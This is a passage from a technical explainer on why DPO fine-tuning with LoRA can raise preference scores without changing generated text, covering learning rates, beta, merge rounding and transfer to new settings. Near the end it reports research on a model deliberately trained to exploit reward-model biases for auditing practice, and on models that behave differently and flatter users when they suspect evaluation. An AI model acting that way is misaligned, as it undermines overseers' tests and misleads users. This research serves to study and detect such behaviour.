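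The same study estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. A dataset of 10,000 pairs with 200-token answers has 4 million answer tokens, so memorising every answer word for word would take about 4 million bits. Recording which answer in each pair is better takes 10,000 bits. The adapter has about 20 times the capacity needed to memorise all the answers, though this comparison is rough because the 2-bit figure comes from synthetic data and very long training.

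### How a small update produces a large margin

The reward margin is a sum over all the tokens in both answers, so it can grow without any single token changing much. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens, and training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.025 nats and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is then 1.0. A chosen token that had a probability of 60% now has 61.5%, a change nobody reading the output would notice.

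Small changes to the weights can add up in a similar way inside the network. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and weights of about 0.02 with random signs, a typical output is about 1.28. Training might then change each weight by 0.00001, which is 0.05% of its size. If these changes have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the output moves by about 0.0006. If each change has the same sign as its input, the output moves by 0.04, or about 3%. This second kind of update needs only rank 1. When the inputs at many tokens share the same pattern, the update shifts the model's predictions at all of them.

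DPO also slows down once the margins are large, because the gradient shrinks. AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the weights can keep moving for a while, but pairs with smaller margins then determine most of the direction. If nearly all the pairs reach a large margin through slight shifts in every token's probability, little training signal will remain even though no token's probability has changed much, and a higher LoRA rank wouldn't prevent this.

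### Why learning rate, steps and beta matter more than rank

If a run changed nothing, raising the rank will make almost no difference early in training. Thinking Machines explains that the product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, one for each row of $A$ and its matching column of $B$, and that dividing by $r$ turns this sum into an average. At the first step, every term has the same expected update, so the average has that expected update too, whatever the rank. In the company's experiments, runs with different ranks had such similar learning curves at the start that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

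The learning rate matters far more. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. For runs under about 100 steps, they suggest a factor of around 15, although they call the evidence preliminary. $B$ starts at zero, and changes to $A$ hardly affect the model until $B$ has grown. A developer who reuses a learning rate from full fine-tuning may therefore set it far too low for LoRA. Manacá's longer DPO run used a rate of 0.000001, a tenth of what Hugging Face suggests for DPO with LoRA.

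The number of steps also sets a limit. AdamW typically changes each number in the adapter by at most about the learning rate per step, so the learning rate times the number of steps is a rough upper bound on how far that number can move. One pass through 1,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes 31 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the numbers in $B$, which start at zero, can then move by at most about 0.0003. A small dataset therefore limits the run long before the adapter's capacity does. Extra epochs add steps, but they repeat the same pairs and so reinforce any artefacts in them.

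Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank doesn't help. The choice of layers also matters. A rank-256 adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers alone, although the two had about the same number of parameters.

Beta determines how large a shift is needed to reach a given loss. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the table shows the shift needed to reach a margin of 4, where the loss on the pair is 0.018.

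| Beta | Relative change needed | Average change per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 0.1 | 40 nats | 0.1 nats |
| 0.01 | 400 nats | 1 nat |

At a beta of 0.5, the loss can fall almost to zero while the model's predictions stay almost the same. At 0.01, the predictions have to change drastically, and most of that change can't come from the chosen answer. If its tokens have a typical probability of 0.55, its log-probability is about −120 nats, so it could gain at most 120 nats even if the model became certain of every token. The rejected answer would have to lose at least 280 nats to reach the 400 needed. A very low beta therefore makes a visible change more likely, but it also pushes down hard on the probability of the rejected text and anything that resembles it.

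### Training a model to talk like a pirate

In informal experiments described in an online discussion in 2026, one researcher used DPO with LoRA to try to make Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, talk like a pirate. Llama 8B, a smaller model from another developer, wrote the training pairs, each with a chosen answer in pirate speech and a rejected answer in normal speech. After training, Qwen still didn't talk like a pirate.

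The researcher then tried training for longer with a higher learning rate, and also tried DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises falls in the chosen answer's probability. Neither solved the problem. Lowering beta worked best. The model then sometimes spoke like a pirate, but its answers got worse on mathematics problems and on prompts like those in the training data. Sometimes it wrote only an endless string of brackets and asterisks.

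A low beta could plausibly produce broken text with these pairs. The rejected answers were ordinary English, so training strongly against them may also have made ordinary English less probable on other prompts. The loss doesn't control where that probability goes. But the researcher didn't report beta or any log-probabilities, so this explanation is a guess.

A second researcher got the same failure with the same model but made the pairs differently. The chosen answers were generated with a system prompt to respond like a pirate, and the rejected answers were normal. The description suggests that the model being trained wrote both. If so, off-policy pairs can't fully explain the failure.

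The second researcher then added a sentence to every prompt, in training and in testing, that asked the model to play a fictional character. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then talked like a pirate on about 60% of held-out prompts. This is a large effect, but the researcher changed the model and the prompt together and didn't report results for either change alone. The researcher also didn't report how often the larger model talked like a pirate before training, and a model asked to play a fictional character will presumably sometimes choose a pirate without any DPO.

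From these results, the researcher proposed two conditions for DPO to produce a behaviour. First, the model has to represent the difference between the chosen and rejected answers as a difference in that behaviour. If it mainly represents another contrast, such as length or formatting, it will learn that instead. Second, the behaviour has to be close enough to what the model already does, measured by KL divergence, that increasing the margin on the training pairs also produces the behaviour on new prompts. The researcher thinks that larger models are more likely to meet the first condition and that the role-play sentence helped with the second.

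Another participant doubted that model size matters much, since today's small models already seem to represent such differences well, but agreed with the second condition. That condition also fits the arithmetic of opening tokens. If a pirate opening has a probability of 0.001%, its log-probability must rise by 10.8 nats to reach 50%. If the role-play sentence has already raised the probability to 5%, a rise of 2.3 nats is enough.

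Supervised fine-tuning on pirate-style answers did change the writing style in the first researcher's project, which mainly used LoRA. Supervised training with a LoRA adapter also taught Manacá-1B to refuse nearly all harmful requests. LoRA adapters can therefore hold such behaviours, and the failures seem to come from the difficulty of learning them through DPO. The pirate experiments are still only weak evidence about the gap between scores and text, because neither researcher reported reward margins or accuracy, so the scores may not have moved much either.

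### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Some evidence suggests that LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt–response pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of text in another. It found that LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also cites evidence that LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does during instruction tuning.

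Thinking Machines later found that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity. On small and medium-sized datasets it matched full fine-tuning, provided that it covered all the layers and had its own learning rate. They measured supervised fine-tuning by the log-probability of stored text, which can change without the output changing. Their reinforcement learning results are more relevant here, because in those experiments they scored answers the model wrote. On mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. In a larger test, models trained with either method began to write longer reasoning and check their own work.

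An adapter far smaller than a typical DPO adapter can therefore change what a model writes. But those experiments didn't include DPO.

Feng and Yang (2026) compared the two methods under DPO in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They used GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The chosen answer was the correct label, and the rejected answer was the wrong one. The table gives the best accuracy on development data.

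| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 89.87% | 87.70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 90.05% | 88.48% |
| Change from DPO | +0.18 points | +0.78 points |

Full fine-tuning was more accurate overall, but DPO improved the LoRA model more. If low rank prevented DPO from changing a model's answers, DPO would probably have improved the LoRA model less than the fully fine-tuned one. A higher rank also didn't help in a separate comparison after three epochs of supervised training, where accuracy was 85.7% at rank 4, 86.3% at rank 8 and 85.2% at rank 16.

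These differences are small and come from single runs. Feng and Yang also write the DPO loss without a reference model. The task can't show a gap between preference scores and generated text, because its answer is a single label. The log-probabilities that DPO trains therefore determine the output directly, and no later tokens can contribute to the preference margin. In a second task, where GPT-2 continued Shakespeare's sonnets, DPO on 65 to 325 pairs improved similarity to the original poems by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale. That is about the standard deviation between random seeds at the sampling temperature Feng and Yang chose.

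The learning rate may explain part of LoRA's shortfall of about 2 points in the Quora task. In the comparison of ranks, Feng and Yang used one learning rate for each method, and LoRA's was only four times that of full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on a different kind of model, an encoder that classifies prompts by safety, with 15 training seeds for each method. LoRA was at first about 2 points behind, and the comparison was inconclusive. After the researchers selected a separate learning rate for each method, LoRA reached 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which made them equivalent to within 1 point.

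Full fine-tuning doesn't remove the other causes of unchanged text either. Chen and colleagues derived the loss threshold at which a wrongly ranked pair flips. It depends only on log-probabilities, so it is the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Late tokens can also supply most of the margin with both methods.

### What gets lost in a merge

Developers often merge a finished adapter into the model by calculating $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and storing the result as ordinary weights, which makes the model faster to run. But the stored weights usually have lower precision than the adapter had during training. The common bfloat16 format keeps 8 significant bits, so neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) explains that a change of less than 0.2% of a weight always rounds back to the old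 value, and a change of up to 0.4% sometimes does.

A short DPO run with a low learning rate can easily stay below this threshold. One example is a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with an alpha of 32 and the usual random starting values for $A$. After 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, the entries of $B$ are at most about 0.00015, and a typical entry of the update is around 0.00001. By Singh's formula, a change of that size can't alter any weight larger than about 0.004. If typical weights are around 0.02, merging the adapter would leave most of the matrix unchanged.

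In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this loss in Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion parameters. They used supervised training with LoRA, not DPO, to improve the model at multi-step coding tasks. The median change to a weight was only 1.5% of the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 values. Merging removed about two thirds of the update's norm. The remaining update also pointed in a different direction, because rounding keeps a change only if it is large relative to the weight, regardless of its importance for the task. Only about 9% of the update remained along its original direction. Merging the same adapter into a version of the model with mostly 8-bit and 4-bit weights removed 93% of the norm.

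After an ordinary LoRA run and a merge into bfloat16, the model solved 63.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line problems. The original model solved 63.3% under the same conditions. Sandha and colleagues trained another adapter with the same data and settings but rounded the weights at every step, so the loss always reflected the model they would release. This version solved 69.1%. Neither merge produced an error message. The comparison doesn't include the ordinary adapter before its merge, so we can't tell exactly how much improvement was lost to rounding during the merge. With 89 tasks and three or four runs per model, some of the difference may be noise.

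*Sol-H3* (2026) gives a more direct measurement for a video-generation model. Merging LoRA adapters into bfloat16 weights changed the model's predictions by 35% compared with keeping the adapters separate. Merging them into 32-bit weights changed the predictions by 6%.

After such a merge, a DPO developer could see excellent training scores but unchanged text, because the software calculates the scores before the merge and users get the merged model. The merged model's scores would also be poor if anyone measured them again, so the mismatch is between two different models. Merging can't explain the Manacá result, because Menezes and colleagues tested the adapter without merging it. Keeping the adapter separate can also weaken its effect. In a smaller Nemotron model, Sandha and colleagues found that separate serving applied the adapter at only 0.4 to 0.5 times its intended strength.

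Full fine-tuning can suffer from the same rounding during training. If the software stores the weights in bfloat16 and keeps no 32-bit copy, it rounds after every step, and small updates are lost. Singh tested this with models that control robots. At a learning rate of 0.0000025, rounding erased more than 99% of the updates to one model's bfloat16 weights, and the robot succeeded in 5.1% of its attempts, compared with 80.9% when a 32-bit copy was kept. The training loss still fell to 0.25 without the copy, compared with 0.19 with it, so the loss showed little sign of the problem. This was supervised training and not DPO, but a developer who switches from LoRA to full fine-tuning at a low learning rate could run into the same problem.

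Sandha and colleagues' results also show that a useful update can be tiny. In their better version, the norm of the change was about 0.003% of the norm of the adapted weights, and fewer than 3% of those weights changed. Late in training, the log-probability of the desired actions had risen by only about 0.0005 nats per token. If a typical refusal had 40 tokens, the log-probability of Manacá's chosen refusals rose about 400 times as much per token, yet the model refused nothing. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the size of a shift in the weights or the scores is evidently a poor predictor of whether the behaviour will change.

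### DPO as a push in one direction

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO hardly needs more than one direction in any case. They start from the same algebra as the "No" and "Never" example, in which a token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ and the token's unembedding $e$. For two candidate tokens in the same position,

$$\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l) = h \cdot (e_{w} - e_{l})$$

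because the normalising term cancels, so moving the hidden state along $e_w - e_l$ raises the difference. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO works as a "steering vector", a fixed push that moves the hidden states for all prompts in roughly the same direction.

One experiment used DPO to train LLaMA-2-7B at a beta of 1 on two collections of human preferences. For each held-out prompt, the change in the final layer's hidden state was compared with the average change over all prompts, and the cosine similarity was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Adding this kind of change to the original model's hidden states improved its answers, up to a point, according to automatic measures of alignment and toxicity. Subtracting the average change from the trained model's hidden states returned its behaviour almost to what it had been before DPO.

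The algebra is less general than the conclusion because it holds only when each answer is a single token. In longer answers, the hidden states differ after the first token where the two texts differ, so the normalising terms don't cancel. The vector $e_w - e_l$ also varies from pair to pair, so the loss alone doesn't imply a direction common to all prompts.

The measurements are better evidence for such a direction, but they don't rule out other changes. A cosine similarity of 0.94 means that a component about a third as long as the whole shift points in other directions, and that component can differ between prompts. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the size of the shift. DPO might move the hidden state a long way for harmful requests and hardly at all for harmless ones, even if it moves both in the same direction.

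If the result holds for other models, it gives another reason to doubt that rank is the bottleneck, since an adapter of rank 16 could easily produce a shift in one direction. However, the rank of a change in hidden states can differ from the rank of the weight update behind it. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in thousands of independent ways and still push most hidden states in the same direction. Raina and colleagues don't report whether they used LoRA, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the shift came from a low-rank update or from full fine-tuning.

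They also claim that DPO teaches a model how to behave and not what to believe. Their experiments measured hidden states and generated text, neither of which establishes what a model believes. Their result is closer to the reverse of the Manacá result, because the output changed while most of the model's internal representations seem to have stayed the same.

A push in one direction could change what the model writes or only its preference scores, depending on the push's length. In experiments by Raina and colleagues, the answers improved as the push grew, but beyond a certain length they began to drift from what the prompt had asked for. A much shorter push might not change the model's most likely first token on any prompt, but it would still shift the log-probabilities of the stored answers, and reward accuracy counts even the smallest shift in the right direction.

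## Which changes carry over to new prompts and settings

A preference shift that changes what a model writes on the training prompts may be too weak to change what it writes elsewhere. How much carries over depends on how much the new setting differs from the training pairs and on what the model already tends to write there.

### Degrees of distance from the training pairs

Suppose a developer uses DPO to make a chat model admit uncertainty when it answers medical questions. Tests of the result can be close to the training data or a long way from it:

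| Test | Example | What differs from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New prompts from the same source | Other medical questions from the same collection | Only the particular questions |
| New topic | Legal questions | Subject and vocabulary |
| New format | A leaflet for patients | The kind of text, and where an expression of doubt would fit |
| A task in which the model acts | Searching records with software tools and emailing a doctor | Instructions, length, goal, and the model's own earlier steps |

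Only the first test is in distribution. The order is approximate, since an unusual topic in a familiar format can be harder than a familiar topic in a new format.

The shift from DPO can shrink in a new setting that lacks the feature the model learned. For example, if DPO mainly made the model more likely to start a direct answer with "I'm not certain, but", the shift may be smaller when the model writes a leaflet, where the phrase has no natural place. The effect of a dataset artefact can disappear in the same way.

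The new prompt may also lead the model to answer in a different style. Training on conversational openings affects the text under a heading like "Side effects" only to the extent that the model represents the two contexts similarly.

Even a shift that carries over completely may not change the text if the model's earlier tendency is stronger in the new setting. The table shows this for shifts in the log-odds of admitting uncertainty, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model admits it.

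| Probability before DPO | After a shift of 3 nats | After a shift of 1.5 nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 83% | 53% |
| 2% | 29% | 8.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

If the stored pairs differed only in whether the answer admits uncertainty, reward accuracy would be 100% in all six cases. The ranking of stored pairs and the generated text therefore need to be tested separately in each new setting.

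### How well the implicit reward ranks new pairs

Researchers often compare DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an extra layer that turns its final hidden state into a score. Both can learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* made this comparison in 2024 with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each model learned from one of three preference datasets, and the researchers then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training data, the accuracies were:

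| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held out from the training dataset | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| From other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

The paper emphasises the gap between the two methods, which averaged 3 percentage points out of distribution and reached 7. But both methods lost 10 points or more on the other datasets, and the implicit reward lost half of its advantage over random guessing. Part of this drop comes from differences in labelling rather than a failure to generalise. People labelled some of the datasets and GPT-4 labelled others, so a model could learn one dataset's standard perfectly and still disagree with another's labels.

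The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate than the explicit one. After training on Chatbot Arena conversations, the smallest model's implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate on two other datasets. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 73.6%, compared with 62.0% for the explicit reward.

Ranking errors can affect generated text if a developer uses the implicit reward to label new training pairs. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 after DPO. Two more rounds on newly generated answers raised it to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

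*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording the answers can reduce an implicit reward's accuracy more than changing the prompts. The researchers trained four small models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers used four fixed wordings of agreement, and the rejected answers used four of disagreement. On new prompts with the same answers, the explicit and implicit rewards were both 100% accurate. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to 2%.

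An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so training must have pushed most of the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The cause is that tokens compete for probability. Suppose training raises token $b$ in some context, and another prompt leads to the same predictions $p$. If only the final layer of the model changes, the log-probability of a token $a$ after that prompt changes in proportion to

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(a) - p(b) + \sum_{v} p(v)^2$$

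The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 40% and "Sure" 30%, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens, so the sum of squares is about 0.25. When training raises "Yes", $\rho$ is about +0.45 for "Yes" itself and −0.45 for "Sure", so "Sure" falls. In the same way, lowering "No" raises "Nope". A pair with "Sure" as the chosen answer and "Nope" as the rejected one therefore gets a negative margin, although its meaning matches the training pairs.

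This derivation keeps the hidden states fixed, but Razin and colleagues still saw the effect when they trained the whole model. The effect did not appear in the single-step test by Kim and colleagues, where an answer close in meaning to the chosen one became more probable. The outcome probably depends on how many tokens the two answers share.

The effect was milder on ordinary chat data. The same study trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and obtained these average accuracies:

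| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

The implicit reward was more accurate on mathematics and code than on held-out pairs from its own training source. The mathematics and code pairs were probably easier to rank, since the preference can't have grown stronger further from the training data. A difference in accuracy between two test sets is therefore a poor measure of how much a trained preference weakens on new data. It is safer to compare the two methods on the same test set. In that comparison, the implicit reward did worse on new wording but better on a new topic.

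That advantage didn't appear when the models learned from mathematics, as both methods were then close to chance on chat and code. On a different set of mathematics pairs, the implicit reward scored 51.5% and the explicit models 98.8%.

Smaller changes in the test pairs have smaller effects. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) applied ordinary DPO to two small models and then altered the test data in controlled ways. Before the alterations, accuracy was 86.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 88.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model. Replacing words in the prompts with synonyms lowered it to 83.2% and 87.8%, changing the mixture of prompt types lowered it to 81.8% and 88.2%, and changing the rule that decides which answer is better lowered it to 82.9% and 86.9%. The last drop doesn't show that the learned preference failed to carry over, because the new rule changed some of the labels.

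*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports less favourable results. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO was correct on 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for a recent explicit reward model of the same size. The two models learned from different data, so the gap may not be due entirely to the implicit form of the reward.

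### Correct rankings without correct answers

Good accuracy on new prompts doesn't guarantee that the model can write the preferred answers. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Each prompt described a network of points, and the task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The chosen answers were valid routes and the rejected ones were not.

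They trained Pythia-1B on these pairs with the DPO loss. On networks outside the training data, the valid route got the higher implicit reward 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than with an explicit reward model. But the model never wrote a valid route, even for networks in its training data.

They also prove that this combination is possible in general. A model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while the total probability of its correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 1.0, that factor is about 22,000. A model that initially gave one correct answer in a trillion could rank every pair correctly and still give only about one correct answer in 45 million.

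This puzzle is an extreme case because a 1-billion-parameter model had little chance of solving it by generating text, whereas admitting uncertainty or refusing a request doesn't require puzzle-solving skill. But the new networks came from the same source as the training data, so a change of topic or format can't explain why the model failed to write valid routes.

### Summaries and advice on a new topic

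Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested whether training improves the text a model generates in a new domain. They trained two models with LoRA, using several methods. In the main test, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

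| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO on Reddit, first run | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| DPO on Reddit, second run | 85.2% | 38.3% |
| PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| DPO on synthetic news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic news answers | 95.7% | 83.4% |

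Only one of the two DPO runs on Reddit was preceded by supervised fine-tuning. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO perform best in the training domain but transfer poorly. Their evidence is the gap between the two columns, which is 32 points in the first DPO run and 38 and 26 points for KTO and ORPO, two other offline methods, but only 4 for GRPO.

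Even before training, the model scored 29 points lower on news articles than on Reddit posts. The first DPO run gained 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. Its news summaries were also about as good as those of the PPO and GRPO models, which had smaller gaps between Reddit and news mainly because they did worse on Reddit. The second run gained 40 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so about half of its improvement carried over. The Llama results on balance suggest that DPO's improvements can carry over to a new topic, although the amount varied a lot with the setup.

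The second test has the opposite problem. The models were trained on answers to engineering questions on Reddit and then answered cooking questions. Win rates in the two domains were close for every method, which is the study's evidence that helpfulness is largely unaffected by the change of domain. But almost none of the Llama model's improvement from DPO carried over to cooking. Its win rate on engineering rose from 54.6% before training to 60.7% and 64.0% in the two DPO runs, while its win rate on cooking rose only from 61.4% to 61.5% and 62.0%.

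Some changes in style did carry over. One trained model was asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, and it explained how the vegetables absorb fat and prevent smoke and fires. The researchers describe this as an engineering persona, and the judge often rated such answers as helpful. A win rate can therefore stay the same while the text changes noticeably.

The results for the other model, OLMo-3-7B, show why the training domain needs its own before-and-after test. Before training, its summaries had win rates of 41.8% on Reddit posts and 39.1% on news, and both DPO runs on Reddit alone changed these by no more than about 3 points. Since the Reddit summaries didn't measurably improve, the lack of change on news isn't evidence that improvements fail to transfer. The study doesn't report reward margins, so it's unknown whether the preference scores changed.

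The best results on news came from pseudo-labelling, which creates training pairs for the new domain without human labels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the chosen summaries, and the original summaries from the news dataset became the rejected ones. Training on a tenth of these pairs worked almost as well as training on all of them, with a win rate of 77.1% for DPO. Pseudo-labelling is a practical remedy, but it adds the new domain to the training data, so its success isn't evidence that a preference learned on Reddit transfers.

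Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries much more uniform. A measure of how much 16 summaries of the same text differ in meaning fell to 0.06–0.07 for the offline methods, compared with 0.23 for ordinary DPO. The win rates may make the methods look better than they are, because the judge compared each new summary with a human-written one, and the training had taught the model to move away from that kind of text.

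### A persona that fades in emails

In a small experiment posted online in 2026, researchers tested whether a trained personality persists when a model takes actions. They used three publicly released models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each with LoRA adapters for personas such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. The models had learned these personas in chat through a combination of DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

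A separate classifier predicted the persona from the text. The researchers scored it with macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections for each persona and averages the results over the personas. The score was about 0.86 to 0.95 on ordinary chat answers, depending on the model. It fell to 0.29 to 0.55 on emails the same models wrote when given a long system prompt, a set of tools and a task that ended with sending an email.

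Some of the persona survived on emails. After the first stage of character training, the models scored 0.18 to 0.26, and the second stage raised the score further. Before any character training, they scored close to 0.09, which is about what guessing among the classifier's 11 categories would give. How much was lost varied considerably between personas.

The classifier may cause part of the drop, since it learned from chat answers and might miss sarcasm in an email that a human reader would notice. In a follow-up test, the researchers removed the tools and the instructions about acting from the prompt and asked the models to draft the same kind of email. Most of the drop disappeared, so the classifier can recognise many of the personas in emails. But the emails from the full task may differ in other ways that confuse it, and only human ratings could show how much of the drop comes from the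 classifier.

The models may also have kept their personas out of the emails because business emails are usually formal. In that case, an earlier habit would have outweighed the trained one. The experiment didn't measure log-probabilities, so we can't tell whether the preference for the persona was missing in these tasks or was present but too weak to affect the text. We also can't say how much of the result is due to DPO, because the final models had been through supervised fine-tuning as well.

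### Two changes that did carry over

DPO has also changed behaviour that its training pairs didn't include. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a model with a deliberate flaw so that other researchers could practise detecting it. The model tended to exploit supposed biases in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong.

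They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that described 52 such biases, then used DPO to make the model act on them. The model itself wrote the answers for the DPO pairs, some under instructions to exploit the biases and others without such instructions. The chosen answers exploited the most biases and the rejected ones the fewest. The researchers kept five biases out of these pairs by removing every example in which a classifier found one of the five or an opportunity to use one.

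After DPO, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often in its generated answers. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, it exploited the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their classifier missed some examples in which a held-out bias would have fitted but didn't appear. Supervised training would teach the model to copy those answers and so leave the bias out. In DPO, the bias would be missing from both answers, so the pair wouldn't teach the model to avoid it, while the contrast between the answers would still teach it to exploit biases in general. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with a more accurate classifier.

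The held-out biases were also not new to the model, because the documents had described all of them. In another test, a news article in the prompt described a bias that was new to the model. Training increased exploitation of this bias only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. DPO seems to have taught the model to act on biases it had already learned about, rather than to exploit any bias it encounters.

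The second case comes from 2026 experiments with two models that change their behavior when they suspect they are being tested. A 49-billion-parameter model adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code, and a 32-billion-parameter model becomes extremely flattering. Both often write in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers used DPO to remove these remarks.

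In each pair, the rejected version was a piece of the model's own reasoning, and the chosen version was the same text without the sentences about testing. The pairs ended before the final answer. They covered everyday requests and left out the behaviours and cues that the researchers later used in the tests. Each model had only about 500 pairs.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-hint model: mentions a possible test | 22% | about 0% |
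| Type-hint model: adds type hints | 14% | 3% |
| Flattering model: mentions a possible test | 99% | 67% |
| Flattering model: flatters the user | 86–89% | 86–89% |

These figures are for prompts with unseen cues that suggest a test, after one round of training for the first model and two for the second. The change in reasoning carried over to new cues and tasks in both models. It also affected the type-hint model's final answers, although DPO had never trained on those answers.

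The flattering model's answers didn't follow its reasoning. When its reasoning treated a situation as real, it flattered the user in 19% of cases before DPO and 69% afterwards. An earlier stage of training had taught it to flatter even without writing any reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it still flattered nearly all the time, while the other model's extra type hints disappeared. This supports the researchers' explanation that the model flatters in direct response to the cue, so training on its reasoning can't change the flattery.

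Both models also left more responses incomplete. The share rose from about 3% to 17% for the type-hint model and from 0.2% to 12% for the other. The researchers excluded these responses from the other figures and report that this didn't affect the trends.

### Which differences could explain the results

The tests in these cases differed from training in different ways. The exploited biases did not appear in the DPO pairs, but the tests still used chat. The reasoning experiments introduced new cues and tasks, but the models still wrote their reasoning in the usual place. The persona experiment changed the format and required the model to act, and much of the trained change did not carry over. The follow-up with drafted emails supports the idea that acting itself matters, because it used the same models and classifier.

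There is also good evidence that changes carry over more readily when they build on existing tendencies. The model that exploited held-out biases had already been trained on text about them, and the effect was much weaker for a bias that appeared only in the prompt. The role-play request in the pirate-speech experiments may have helped in a similar way.

The starting rates could explain why the remarks about testing almost disappeared in one model and stayed common in the other. A fall from 99% to 67% is a shift of about 3.9 nats in log-odds, and the same shift would lower a rate of 22% to 0.6%. DPO may therefore have had a similar effect on both models, but the models differed in so many ways that this match could be a coincidence.

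The data may have affected which changes carried over. The pairs about biases covered 46 biases, so the update they shared was probably to exploit whichever bias fitted the prompt. The pairs about testing differed only in the deleted sentences, which left little room for artefacts other than length. Both datasets also used the model's own text. But neither study varied these features separately, and Manacá-1B's pairs also used the model's own text, so the role of these features is still a guess.

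The learning rate doesn't explain the pattern on its own. The experiments on reasoning used a rate of 0.00005, 50 times the rate in Manacá-1B's longer run, for a similar or smaller number of steps. That may be why about 500 pairs were enough, and perhaps why so many answers were incomplete. But Sheshadri and colleagues used a rate of 0.0000005, half of Manacá's, and still changed what their model wrote.

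Model size is the least certain explanation. The two successful cases used models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, while the persona experiment used models of 4 to 8 billion. Larger models may well represent a general trait more clearly, but no study compared sizes under the same training, and one Llama-3.1-8B run on Reddit summaries carried nearly all of its improvement over to news.

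## Finding the cause in a given run, and what changes the output

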